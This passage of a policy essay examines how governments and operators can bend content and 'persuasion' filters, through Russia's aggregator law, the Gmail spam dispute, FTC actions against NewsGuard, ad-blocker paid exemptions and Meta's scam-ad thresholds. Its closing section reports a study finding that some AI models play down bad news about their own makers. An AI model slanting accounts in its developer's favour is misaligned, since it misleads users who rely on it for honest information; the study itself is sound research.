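Suppose an exclusive is worth £10 million to an outlet and staying in office is worth £90 million to the government. The government can't hand over cash directly, so it spends £2 to deliver each £1 of benefit. Silencing one outlet would cost £20 million and silencing four would cost £80 million, so the government would pay in either case. Silencing five would cost £100 million, more than staying in office is worth. The government wouldn't pay only four of the five either, because the fifth could still break the story.

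Filters probably offer less protection than the same number of newspapers, because an operator gains less by refusing to hide a story. People hear about a story that a newspaper breaks, and some become readers, but people behind other filters don't know that anything is missing, so few of them switch. If refusing were worth only £1 million to an operator, the same government could afford to capture more than 40 operators. Products that share a list, as Chrome, Firefox and Safari do, count as one operator.

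In Besley and Prat's model, a government has to win over media outlets one at a time, so more outlets are harder to control. Having ten filter operators instead of one may not give the same protection, because a single law can apply to all of them.

### Liability and purchasing

Russia used legal liability to influence the ranking of news. A 2016 law, which took effect in January 2017, makes the owner of a news aggregator with more than a million daily visitors responsible for the accuracy of the news it displays, except for stories repeated from outlets registered with the state's media regulator. Yandex, which ran the country's leading search engine and showed five top headlines on its home page, responded by dropping unregistered outlets from Yandex News, including Meduza, an independent Russian publication based in Latvia.

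The law could change which stories ranked highest on Yandex without requiring the company to favour anyone. Suppose an aggregator ranks stories by how many outlets cover them. Ten outlets, two of them registered, report a protest, and six registered outlets report the opening of a bridge. Before the law, the protest leads by ten to six. Afterwards, only registered outlets count, so the bridge leads by six to two under the same formula. The company can still truthfully describe its algorithm as neutral, because the bias comes from the state's decision about which outlets are counted.

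Meduza reported in 2022 that the top five headlines on Yandex News now came from a list of about 15 outlets acceptable to the Kremlin. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Lev Gershenzon, a former head of Yandex News, publicly accused former colleagues of helping to hide the war from at least 30 million people. Russia had also made it a crime to spread what it considered false information about its army, so it is hard to tell how much of the missing coverage was due to the 2016 law. Later that year, Yandex sold the news service to VK, a company with close ties to the state.

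The United States has no comparable law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer protection and competition agency, has proposed applying consumer law to what AI systems tell people. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment in July 2026. It deals with developers who alter their models' outputs to comply with state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). If a state required AI systems to soften manipulative language, an operator might risk a state penalty for leaving a message alone and an FTC penalty for changing it. The operator would then have a strong reason to find out what both state and FTC officials wanted.

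Governments can have a similar effect through purchasing, without imposing a penalty. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order covers only government purchases, but a company that would rather maintain one model than two may apply the standards to the model it sells to all its customers, including any firm that builds a filter on it.

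### The Gmail dispute

The Republican Party has tried most of the available ways to put pressure on Gmail. It began after an audit found that Gmail sent far more Republican than Democratic campaign email to spam during the 2020 election. In April 2022, the Republican National Committee and the party's Senate and House campaign committees complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. They argued that the filter was an illegal corporate gift to Joe Biden and other Democrats.

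Google replied that the filter applied the same policies to all bulk senders and learned from users who marked messages as spam. It also argued that the audit had tested only 34 Gmail accounts, on a service with 1.5 billion users, and had ignored whether senders had authenticated their mail. On 10 January 2023 the FEC found "no reason to believe" that Google had broken the law. The FEC's *MUR 7991* (2023) explains that a service a company runs for genuine commercial reasons isn't a campaign contribution, even if a candidate benefits. The FEC found Google's account of its purpose credible but did not test the filter, so its decision doesn't establish whether Gmail treated the parties' mail equally.

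The complaint had some effect before the FEC rejected it. The Hill's *FEC dismisses GOP complaint that Gmail spam filters favored Democrats* mentions a pilot programme that Google launched after the complaint. Google had asked the FEC whether it could exempt campaigns from its usual spam detection, and the FEC agreed in August 2022. Campaigns of either party could enrol, but charities and shops could not. Mail from enrolled campaigns would reach the inbox unless it broke rules, such as those against phishing, or the recipient opted out. Google ended the programme after a few months, in January 2023.

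In October 2022 the Republican National Committee sued Google in California, alleging that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. The committee also alleged that the diversions stopped once it sued, although it was sending even more mail before the November election. Google denied any political purpose and argued in court that "the same Gmail algorithm" handled the Democrats' mail, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*.

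Judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed the case in 2023 but let the committee revise parts of it, then dismissed it for good on 31 July 2024. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services that filter objectionable material in good faith. In the second ruling, the judge thought the monthly pattern and its sudden end made bad faith plausible enough to deny Google that protection at an early stage. But the committee still had to show that Google had broken a law, and it couldn't. The law professor Goldman reports in *Court Blows Up Gmail’s Section 230 Protection* that the judge called the allegations "certainly concerning" if true and left the policy question to legislators. In the 2023 ruling, Calabretta had pointed out that all three mail services in the audit leaned one way or the other, and that the committee had offered no way to decide how much bias was too much.

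The Republican National Committee (2025) appealed. On 28 August 2025, while the appeal was pending, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company. Ferguson relied on press reports, including a *New York Post* story that Gmail had flagged links to the Republican donation platform WinRed as suspicious, and on public comments, including one from the party's Senate and House committees. He wrote that the filter might be an unfair or deceptive practice if it kept people from receiving political messages they expected, and that this could lead to an investigation. In a footnote, he supported the reports by citing a leaked video of executives reacting unhappily to Trump's election in 2016.

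The letter contained no test of the filter and no finding against Google. Its legal theory also differed from the committee's. Calabretta had held that the harm to the committee didn't count under California's unfair competition law because the committee was neither a Gmail user nor a competitor of Google, and that Gmail users weren't substantially injured by occasionally finding wanted mail in the spam folder. Ferguson argued that those users were being harmed. A court might have rejected that argument too, but Google could have ended the dispute by letting through more of one party's mail, and people outside the company might not have known. There is no public evidence that it did.

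On 16 January 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal. In the Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), three judges went through the claims in turn:

- **Common carriage.** California law requires some businesses that carry people, goods or messages to accept all customers. The judges doubted that this law covered email. Even if it did, Google provided the filter to its own users, and the committee wasn't one of them.
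- **Negligence.** Google had no special relationship with the committee that would create a duty of care, and such a duty might discourage useful spam filtering.
- **Discrimination.** The committee had neither used Gmail nor tried to sign up, so it could not sue under the state's civil rights law.
- **Unfair competition.** The committee wanted an injunction, but by its own account the diversions had stopped in October 2022.
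- **Intentional interference.** This claim required some other unlawful act, and the committee had not identified one.

The judges ruled that the committee had no case even if its account of events was true, so no court examined whether Google had diverted the emails deliberately. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, argues that the evidence of partisan bias was never credible and that Republican emails may simply have looked more like spam. The audit's comparisons of similar emails give some reason to doubt that Republican emails looked more like spam, but complaints from recipients remain a possible innocent explanation.

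The ruling is not a precedent, but its reasoning would make it harder to challenge a persuasion filter suspected of bias. Senders are the most likely to notice that their messages are going missing, but they will often lack a legal claim because the filter serves somebody else. Recipients may have a claim, but they seldom know what they missed. If courts won't hear the senders, one of the few ways to challenge a filter is a letter from a regulator, who is appointed by the party in power.

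### Apple's text screening

Republicans raised a similar complaint about a text message filter in iOS 26, the iPhone software that Apple released in September 2025. The filter can put texts from unknown senders in a separate folder and silence their notifications. That July, before the release, the National Republican Senatorial Committee warned in a memo that this could cost it more than $25 million and the party as a whole $500 million. The committee estimated that 70% of small donations came through text messages and that iPhones made up 60% of American mobile phones.

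If donors own iPhones at the same rate as everyone else, then by those figures about 42% of small donations come from texts to iPhones. The party would lose all of that money only if every iPhone user turned the screening on and nobody gave money after opening the folder. Apple said the setting was off by default, so a loss close to that size is unlikely. The committee also had an interest in making the threat look large.

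Apple's filter applies the same rule to senders who aren't in the user's contacts, whatever their texts say, so it treats a Republican campaign, a Democratic one and a dentist's office alike. It could still hurt one party more if that party relied more on texts to strangers. That party could reasonably complain, but it would have the same reason to complain if the filter were removing real abuse that came mostly from its side.

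### NewsGuard and the advertising agencies

The FTC has gone further with NewsGuard, an American firm whose journalists rate news sites for reliability. Advertisers have used such ratings to avoid advertising on sites with low scores. Like Spamhaus, NewsGuard doesn't block anything itself and has power only if other companies act on its judgements. The FTC has largely dealt with those companies.

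In November 2024 Ferguson, then a commissioner and not yet chairman, wrote on X that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts to censor conservative media. The following May, the FTC ordered the firm to hand over records of its ratings, methods and communications going back to 2018. NewsGuard eventually supplied more than 41,000 pages, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the FTC, alleging that the investigation was retaliation for its journalism. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) quotes a speech in which Ferguson described the FTC's "tremendous array of investigative tools" and its power to make online publishers do what the agency said.

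By then the FTC had also restricted one of the largest potential buyers of the ratings. In September 2025 it allowed the advertising group Omnicom to acquire its rival IPG on condition that Omnicom not withhold advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual client expressly asked it to. In April 2026 the FTC reached similar settlements with WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. It told a court that their conditions were essentially the same as Omnicom's and covered viewpoints on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Both subjects are close to what NewsGuard measures. After a later settlement with Havas, all the agencies the FTC calls the "Big Six" were subject to such an order.

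The FTC has a serious argument for these orders. According to its complaint, the agencies agreed through their trade associations on a common minimum standard for the sites where they would advertise, instead of competing to offer advertisers different standards. The FTC alleges that NewsGuard and a similar organisation, the Global Disinformation Index, used this standard's "misinformation" category to cut off money from political viewpoints they disliked. If so, a small group set one rule for a whole industry, which is the danger of a shared blocklist. The agencies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

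The remedy also goes beyond stopping the agencies from acting together, because even an agency that independently decided to avoid unreliable news sites would need its clients' express instructions. The FTC approved the April settlements by one vote to none, since one commissioner had recused himself and there was no other commissioner to vote. Besley and Prat's model helps explain why the approach could succeed. NewsGuard could in principle sell its ratings to thousands of advertisers, but the FTC needed to bind only six companies, two of which were merging, to reach much of the market.

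On 16 April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, telling the court that the new settlements had resolved the matter. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made the harm worse. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to suspend the FTC's restrictions while the case continued, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. She did not rule on whether the FTC had retaliated. NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges have since questioned its lawyer about that harm.

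Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, did better against the same agency. In August 2025 a judge granted it a preliminary injunction against an FTC investigation, and in October an appeals court left the injunction in force, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). The injunction protected Media Matters while the case went on, though it wasn't a final verdict. An operator that gives in to an investigation early may never find out whether it would have won.

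### Requests with a threat behind them

The US Supreme Court unanimously affirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* in May 2024 that officials may tell a company they think it is wrong and ask it to change, but may not threaten to punish it if it refuses to suppress speech. The case concerned a New York regulator who had allegedly pressured insurers to drop a gun-rights group. The harder problem is proving that a threat caused a company to remove particular content.

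Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration, alleging that officials had pressed Facebook, Twitter and other platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. A trial judge agreed with much of this and restricted contact between the government and the platforms. On 26 June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case (SCOTUSblog, *Murthy v. Missouri*). Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' actions and the restrictions the plaintiffs complained of (Howe, *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*). The majority did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

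A sender who suspected officials of influencing a persuasion filter would find such a link even harder to show. Suppose an operator lowered its threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 after a call from a ministry. The change would affect millions of messages, including many that nobody in the ministry had thought about, and any one sender would have to show that their message disappeared because of a conversation they hadn't heard.

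The parties settled the case in March 2026, when the Trump administration represented the government. The settlement bars three health and cybersecurity agencies from threatening to punish social media companies unless they suppress protected speech. The agencies can still give the companies information or publicly call a post wrong, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. The settlement lasts ten years, applies to only five platforms, and protects only the plaintiffs' own accounts (Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*). It doesn't bind the FTC or cover Gmail or any filter on a phone.

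The two sides describe this outcome differently. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* refers to a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", but those words come from the trial judge, whose order the Supreme Court overturned, and from the dissenting justices. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden 'Settlement' Is A Fake Victory* points out that the states had lost in the Supreme Court. The settlement puts real limits on the three agencies, but an administration that wanted to condemn its predecessor gave up very little by agreeing to it.

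A few weeks later, in April 2026, another court ruled against that administration over its own demands. The plaintiffs had created an app, EyesUp, and a Facebook group that people used to share information about immigration enforcement, and Apple and Facebook had removed them. Judge Jorge Alonso found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in proving that Attorney General Pam Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had unconstitutionally coerced the companies. He wrote that they had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Trump Admin In Battle Over ICE Monitoring Tools*. Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also accused both officials of repeatedly threatening to prosecute.

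Unlike the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, these plaintiffs could point to a specific demand and a specific removal. Courts may therefore catch an official who publicly demands the removal of one app more easily than one who quietly persuades a company to change a general policy, although the policy change can affect far more people.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has changed its general policies under administrations of both parties. In August 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressured the company in 2021 to remove posts about COVID-19, including jokes. He said Meta had made its own decisions, but that he regretted not objecting more openly. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta stopped using professional fact-checkers in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Zuckerberg also announced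 that Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters removed a post, and acknowledged that they would therefore catch fewer harmful posts.

That last change amounts to raising a threshold. It may have been a good decision, since it would also reduce how many innocent posts Meta removed. Trump had previously threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump said "probably". Meta's executives didn't need an order to know what the new president would like, and a user could not have shown a court why the filters now allowed or removed their post.

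### Staff and owners

Companies often hire people whom politicians already trust. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, led Meta's policy team until January 2025. His successor, Joel Kaplan, had worked in George W. Bush's White House. Meta announced the change days before it ended its fact-checking programme. It is normal for a company to want someone who can talk to the party in power, and that person's sense of what is reasonable can affect the company's rules without anyone breaking a law.

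Ownership gives a government more lasting influence. In 2009 Yandex sold Russia's state-controlled Sberbank a single "golden share" for €1, which allowed the bank to veto the sale of a large stake in the company. Yandex's managers then knew that the state could block a deal they wanted, although the share gave it no direct say over the news.

A law can also force a change of owner. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell its American business or face a ban, and left the president to decide whether a proposed sale was good enough. A new company took over the American operations in January 2026. One of its three main investors is Oracle, a software firm whose co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump. The new company controls content moderation and is responsible for retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Within days, users complained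 that TikTok was suppressing posts critical of Trump, and the company blamed a power failure at a data centre. Users could not tell from their own feeds which explanation was right. The law had a plausible purpose, to stop a rival government from controlling what Americans saw, but it also gave the American president influence over who would take over that control.

### When a state has good reason to intervene

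People elect governments partly to protect them from harms that they can't deal with alone. Few people can trace a fraud ring across several countries or tell that a hundred friendly accounts belong to a foreign intelligence service. A government may be able to do both, but it couldn't pass on what it found if its officials were barred from talking to filter operators. Voters can also remove a government but not the operator of a filter, so a filter controlled only by its owner isn't obviously safer than one regulated by law.

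Buzzell (2023), in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, considers whether democratic states should defend their citizens against hostile information campaigns. Buzzell largely rejects the objection that this treats people like children, because everyone depends on a shared supply of information, much as they depend on clean air, and no one person can maintain it. But Buzzell also thinks states should address the causes of the problem rather than concentrate on filtering out bad content. Conflicting reports about an explosion at a Gaza hospital in October 2023 spread around the world within hours, too fast for fact-checks and labels to keep up. AI filters might be quick enough, but they would not know what had happened at the hospital any sooner than anyone else.

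The European Union's ban on RT and Sputnik, two news organisations controlled by the Russian state, is a useful test of the case for intervention. The EU adopted the ban days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Broadcasters and internet providers had to stop carrying the two outlets, and the European Commission interpreted the ban as also covering search results and reposts on social media. RT France challenged the ban, but in July 2022 the EU's General Court upheld it as a proportionate response to propaganda for a war of aggression, noting that it was temporary and that RT's journalists could still do research and interviews in the EU.

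The ban seems to have had only a modest effect on what people wrote. In *Censorship in Democracy*, Marcel Caesmann and colleagues (2024) analysed about 776,000 tweets by 133,000 users. People who had interacted with RT or Sputnik posted less pro-Russian material after the ban, especially those whose earlier posts were the most slanted, but they returned to their earlier level within about two weeks. Other pro-Russian accounts appear to have posted more to fill the gap. The study measures what people tweeted, which may differ from what they believed. Enforcement was also weak. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation, found that large internet providers still failed to block most attempts to open the banned sites.

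On this record, the ban looks less useful than its supporters hoped and less dangerous than its critics feared. The same order would be much more effective if most people used one persuasion filter. A filter that read every message and page could recognise an RT article even after someone had copied it to a new site, translated it or paraphrased it in a text to a friend. It could also remove accounts that tried to replace RT. A future government could use the same system against something else.

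The EU's ban and Russia's aggregator law were both public, so publicity alone does not distinguish protection from capture. The most important difference is whose speech the government could restrict. The EU restricted a foreign state's outlets and left European newspapers free to criticise the EU, the ban and the war. Russia's regulator decided which domestic outlets an aggregator could safely show, including those that criticised the Russian government. A state has a much better claim to screen out foreign agents or fraudsters than to judge its own critics, although it may be tempted to call those critics foreign agents.

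For that reason, someone independent has to check who the targets are. RT France knew about the order against it and got a court ruling in less than five months. The senders in the Gmail dispute never got a ruling on the facts, and someone who lost readers after a private call between a minister and an operator might not even know there was anything to challenge. A government that wants a filter to block something should therefore have to name the target in a published order that expires unless renewed, and senders and users should be able to challenge the order in court. Officials could still share evidence of fraud or foreign operations with the operator, provided that they kept a record and the operator could refuse to act without penalty.

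Even a legitimate order can be a bad one. The EU has added many more outlets to its list since 2022, and each addition needs its own justification. Emergencies also make it hard to wait for a court, but a government can act first and defend its decision soon afterwards, as the EU did when it acted within days of an invasion. A government has much less excuse for secrecy when it wants a filter to block messages about its own performance or an election it is contesting.

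## How the operator's own business interests bend a filter

An operator can slant a filter to make money even without government pressure. It can charge senders to get past the filter, set the threshold to protect its revenue, block a rival's products, or play down criticism of itself. Companies have already done these things, or been seriously accused of doing them, with ad blockers, mail filters, search rankings and AI models.

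### Paying to get past an ad blocker

Adblock Plus is a free browser extension that hides ads. Advertising is paid persuasion, so an ad blocker is one of the closest existing things to a persuasion filter. Eyeo, the extension's developer, earns money by letting some ads through.

The extension uses two lists, both on by default. One blocks almost all ads, and the other exempts ads that meet Eyeo's "Acceptable Ads" criteria, which rule out pop-ups, dancing animations and autoplaying videos, according to Fortune (2016). More than 90% of users keep the default settings, according to *Werbeblocker III* (2019), a ruling by Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof.

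About 90% of participants paid nothing to be on the exempt list, according to Williams (2016) in *Acceptable Ads explained*, a post on the Adblock Plus blog. An advertiser has to pay if it would gain more than 10 million extra ad views a month, and the fee is usually 30% of the extra revenue. Williams wrote that a site where 5% of ad views are blocked would need 200 million views a month to reach that level. Those that paid included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the ad company Taboola, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Engadget's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft escape Adblock Plus, for a price* (2015).

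Williams denied that this was "pay-to-play", saying that every ad has to meet the criteria whether or not the advertiser pays. But a large advertiser also has to pay. If it refuses, Adblock Plus keeps blocking its ads even when they meet the criteria, which protects Eyeo's income and does little for the user.

The criteria also barely address whether an ad is honest. For *Sheep's clothing, wolfish impact* (2025), Roongta, Jose and colleagues collected ads in the United States and Germany using browsers set up to look like those of adults and minors. Browsers with Adblock Plus and Acceptable Ads received 13.6% more problematic ads on average than browsers with no ad blocker, and 21.8% more when the user appeared to be under age. "Problematic" included deceptive claims, fake buttons and content unsuitable for the audience. A language model labelled the ads, and its labels agreed well but not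 perfectly with those of human experts. Roongta and colleagues suggest that rules about appearance may put off the better ad networks and leave the worse ones to dominate the list.

### What the German courts decided

In 2016 a court in Cologne ruled that Eyeo could block the publisher Axel Springer's ads but could not charge to unblock them. Two years later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Axel Springer's entire claim, as DW's *Top German court rules online ad blockers legal* (2018) reported. The court held that offering an ad blocker was not an unfair commercial practice, even if advertisers could pay for exemptions, according to the law firm Morrison & Foerster's *German Federal Court*.

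Companies in the broadcaster RTL's group then had more success with antitrust law. A court in Munich had dismissed their case because at most slightly over 20% of German internet users had Adblock Plus, too few to make Eyeo dominant. In October 2019 the Bundesgerichtshof ruled that this was the wrong measure. It reasoned that Eyeo was selling access to the people who had installed its blocker, and would dominate that market if websites had no other economically sensible way to reach them. The court noted that Eyeo was offering only to remove an obstacle it had created.

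Suppose a website would earn €100,000 a year from ads shown to Adblock Plus users. If it paid Eyeo €30,000 to unblock the ads, it would be €70,000 better off than if it stayed blocked. Even if it paid €90,000, it would gain €10,000. Unless the site can reach those users some other way, competition won't hold the price down.

The court left open whether Eyeo had broken the law. It told the Munich court to find out whether websites had workable alternatives, such as persuading visitors to switch the blocker off, and whether a 30% fee was justified. Eyeo's interest in sharing advertising revenue deserved protection only if the arrangement served users or the revenue covered the blocker's costs plus a reasonable profit. The judges also doubted that the fee should depend on a site's revenue, since exempting a large site costs Eyeo about as much as exempting a small one. *Ad blocker could contravene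 German cartel law* (Henrich, 2020) points out that this weighing of interests could still have led to the blocker being declared unlawful. Axel Springer has since tried copyright law, and the Bundesgerichtshof sent that case back to a lower court too, according to Heise's *Copyright*.

The antitrust ruling shows why an operator can profit from a filter that covers far less than half the population. An operator whose filter is used by 20% of voters would struggle to hide a story from a country. It could still charge a charity for access to donors who use the filter, because the charity can't reach those donors through another one.

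### Paying to get past a spam filter

In February 2006 AOL and Yahoo, two of the largest email providers at the time, announced that they would let companies pay to skip their junk filters. The price would be between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message (Associated Press, *Yahoo, AOL to charge some e-mail senders*, 2006). A company called Goodmail would check the senders, and AOL would mark their messages as certified (Seltzer, *Goodmail, One Year Later*, 2007). This helped users tell a bank's message from a forgery.

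More than 50 groups, including the trade union federation AFL-CIO and Gun Owners of America, launched a campaign against what they called AOL's email tax, according to Free Press' *Diverse Coalition Teams Up to Fight AOL's 'Email Tax'* (2006). By May, 600 organisations had joined and 350,000 people had signed, according to a letter published by MacTech (2006). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that AOL would profit from its own filter's mistakes. EFF's *"Certified Mail" Allows Mass Mailers to Bypass Spam Filters* warned that if groups did not pay, their email could be delivered less and less reliably.

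AOL went ahead, but the worst fears seem to have been exaggerated. The fact-checking site Snopes pointed out that AOL and Yahoo would still accept unpaid mail. A cent per message was perhaps a hundred times the normal cost of sending a bulk newsletter, according to the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, so the service made sense mainly for bank statements and order confirmations. At that price, a charity would have paid $10,000 to send a million appeals. Goodmail closed in 2011.

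During the campaign, in April 2006, AOL's filter also blocked emails to AOL users that mentioned DearAOL.com, the protest site against AOL. EFF reported that the messages were returned as undeliverable. AOL blamed a software fault that it said had also affected dozens of other links, and nobody has shown that the blocking was deliberate. According to EFF, quoted in CDRinfo's *AOL Blocks Emails from Opponents To Charged Emails*, it lasted about a day and ended some twenty minutes after EFF publicised it.

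### Meta's threshold for scam advertising

Meta's documents show how much money can depend on a filter's threshold. Reuters obtained a cache of them and began publishing its findings in November 2025, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. It charged advertisers more if they fell below that threshold but still looked suspicious.

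In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion scam ads with clear signs of fraud a day, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

The formula for a threshold given earlier compares only the harm of wrongly blocking something, *W*, with the harm of letting manipulation or fraud through, *M*. On that formula, a 95% threshold suits someone who considers a wrong ban 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster. That might be defensible, because a ban can ruin a small business that depends on its ads. But an advertising company also loses revenue, *R*, whenever it bans anyone, guilty or innocent. If *p* is the probability of fraud, the company does better by banning the advertiser when

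*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W* + *R*, which is the same as *p* > (*W* + *R*) / (*W* + *M*).

Suppose the company counts a missed fraudster as a loss of 1 and a wrong ban as a loss of 4. With no revenue at stake, it would ban an advertiser when the probability of fraud exceeded 4 / 5, or 80%. If the advertiser's business is worth 0.75 on the same scale, that threshold rises to 4.75 / 5, or 95%. If the business is worth 1 or more, the company never gains by banning the advertiser on suspicion, however strong.

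The documents show managers weighing enforcement against revenue, though they do not show how Meta arrived at 95%. According to one document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take action that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million. That is under 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the scam ads it considered legally riskiest. Revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes.

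Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view": the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads, and the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. According to Stone, the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and in tests they had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's revenue. If so, the surcharge was more than a way to profit from fraud. But it did not warn the people who still saw the ads.

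Meta's experience with advertisers in China suggests technical limits were only part of the problem. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

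A persuasion filter run by an advertising company could give paying customers the same benefit of the doubt. Suppose it blocked unpaid messages that scored above 0.7 for manipulation but paid ads only above 0.95. In the dispute over the tram line, the filter would show the whole city a developer's ad that scored 0.8 but block a resident's message with the same score. Companies that might build such filters are also starting to sell ads inside their AI assistants, according to Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026), though Adblock Plus has a commercial interest in making people worry about such ads.

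### When a filter blocks a competitor

American law gives the makers of filters wide protection from lawsuits. Section 230 contains the good-faith rule at issue in the Gmail case and a second clause that protects companies that give others the technical means to restrict objectionable material. The second clause does not mention good faith, and it is more likely than the first to cover a filter that people install on their own devices.

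The leading case is *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009). Zango offered free videos and games to people who let its software show them ads. It sued Kaspersky, a security company whose program blocked the software as harmful. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Kaspersky was immune from liability because it considered the software objectionable. There is a good reason for this rule, since without it anyone whose software was blocked could sue every antivirus company that blocked it, and few companies would risk blocking anything doubtful.

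One of the judges, Raymond Fisher, agreed with the result but worried about where the rule might lead. He imagined a browser, arguably also protected by the clause, that filtered search results to hide sites critical of its maker or favourable to its competitors.

The same court limited the immunity ten years later in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Enigma and Malwarebytes both sold security software. In 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began flagging Enigma's programs as potentially unwanted, which Enigma said was an attempt to take its customers. Malwarebytes said its criteria were legitimate. The judges ruled two to one that a company can't claim immunity if it blocks a competitor's product in order to harm competition, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

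Operators still have a lot of discretion. They may block a rival for genuine reasons, and the rival can seldom prove that the reasons were bad. Businesses that don't compete with the operator get less help from *Enigma*. In 2020 a California judge found Malwarebytes immune from a suit by Asurvio, which sold software for updating device drivers, because the two companies weren't direct competitors. A newspaper or charity blocked by a persuasion filter would probably be in Asurvio's position. Even without immunity, an operator isn't automatically liable, as the Gmail case showed.

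The operator's choice of words may also affect its legal risk. In 2023 the appeals court let Enigma pursue a false advertising claim over the labels "malicious" and "threat", which it considered statements of fact, but it treated "potentially unwanted program" as an opinion. An operator that called a message "potentially manipulative" might therefore be safer from a lawsuit than one that called it a scam, although readers would learn less from the vaguer label.

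European regulators have taken a harder line on search rankings. In the Google Shopping case, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google's algorithms demoted rival comparison sites, partly because they had little original content. Google did not apply the same algorithms to its own service, which it displayed in a prominent box at or near the top of the results. According to the Commission, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on the fourth page, while the first page received about 95% of clicks. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024.

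Demoting sites with little original content may well have been good for users. The American FTC investigated Google's treatment of rivals and closed the case in 2013, concluding that the changes could plausibly be seen as improvements. The deciding issue in the European case was that Google had exempted itself from the demotion. A persuasion filter could similarly demote high-pressure sales messages everywhere except in its operator's own shop. EU law now forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, but it is less clear how that would apply to how a company treats articles about itself.

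### How AI models discuss their makers

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether AI models play down bad news about the companies that made them. The study used 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked three models from each company to discuss them, using 25 prompts. Some prompts asked the model to summarise the story or say whether to boycott the company. Others asked whether the story was accurate and whether its author was fair, which are close to the questions a persuasion filter would have to answer. Other AI models graded each response from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness, with higher scores for responses more favourable to the company.

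Finke and Casper had to allow for some companies having milder scandals and some models being more favourable to every company. Suppose one company's models average 3.4 for favourability when they discuss its own scandals and 3.0 when they discuss other companies'. Everyone else's models average 2.8 on the first company's scandals and 3.0 on the rest. The company's own models are 0.4 points more favourable about its scandals than about others', while everyone else's models are 0.2 points less favourable, so the company's models are partial by 0.6 points. The study made this comparison with a statistical model that also adjusted for the story, the prompt and the grader, and expressed the result on a scale from −1 to 1.

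| Company | Partiality to itself | 95% confidence interval | Approximate points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

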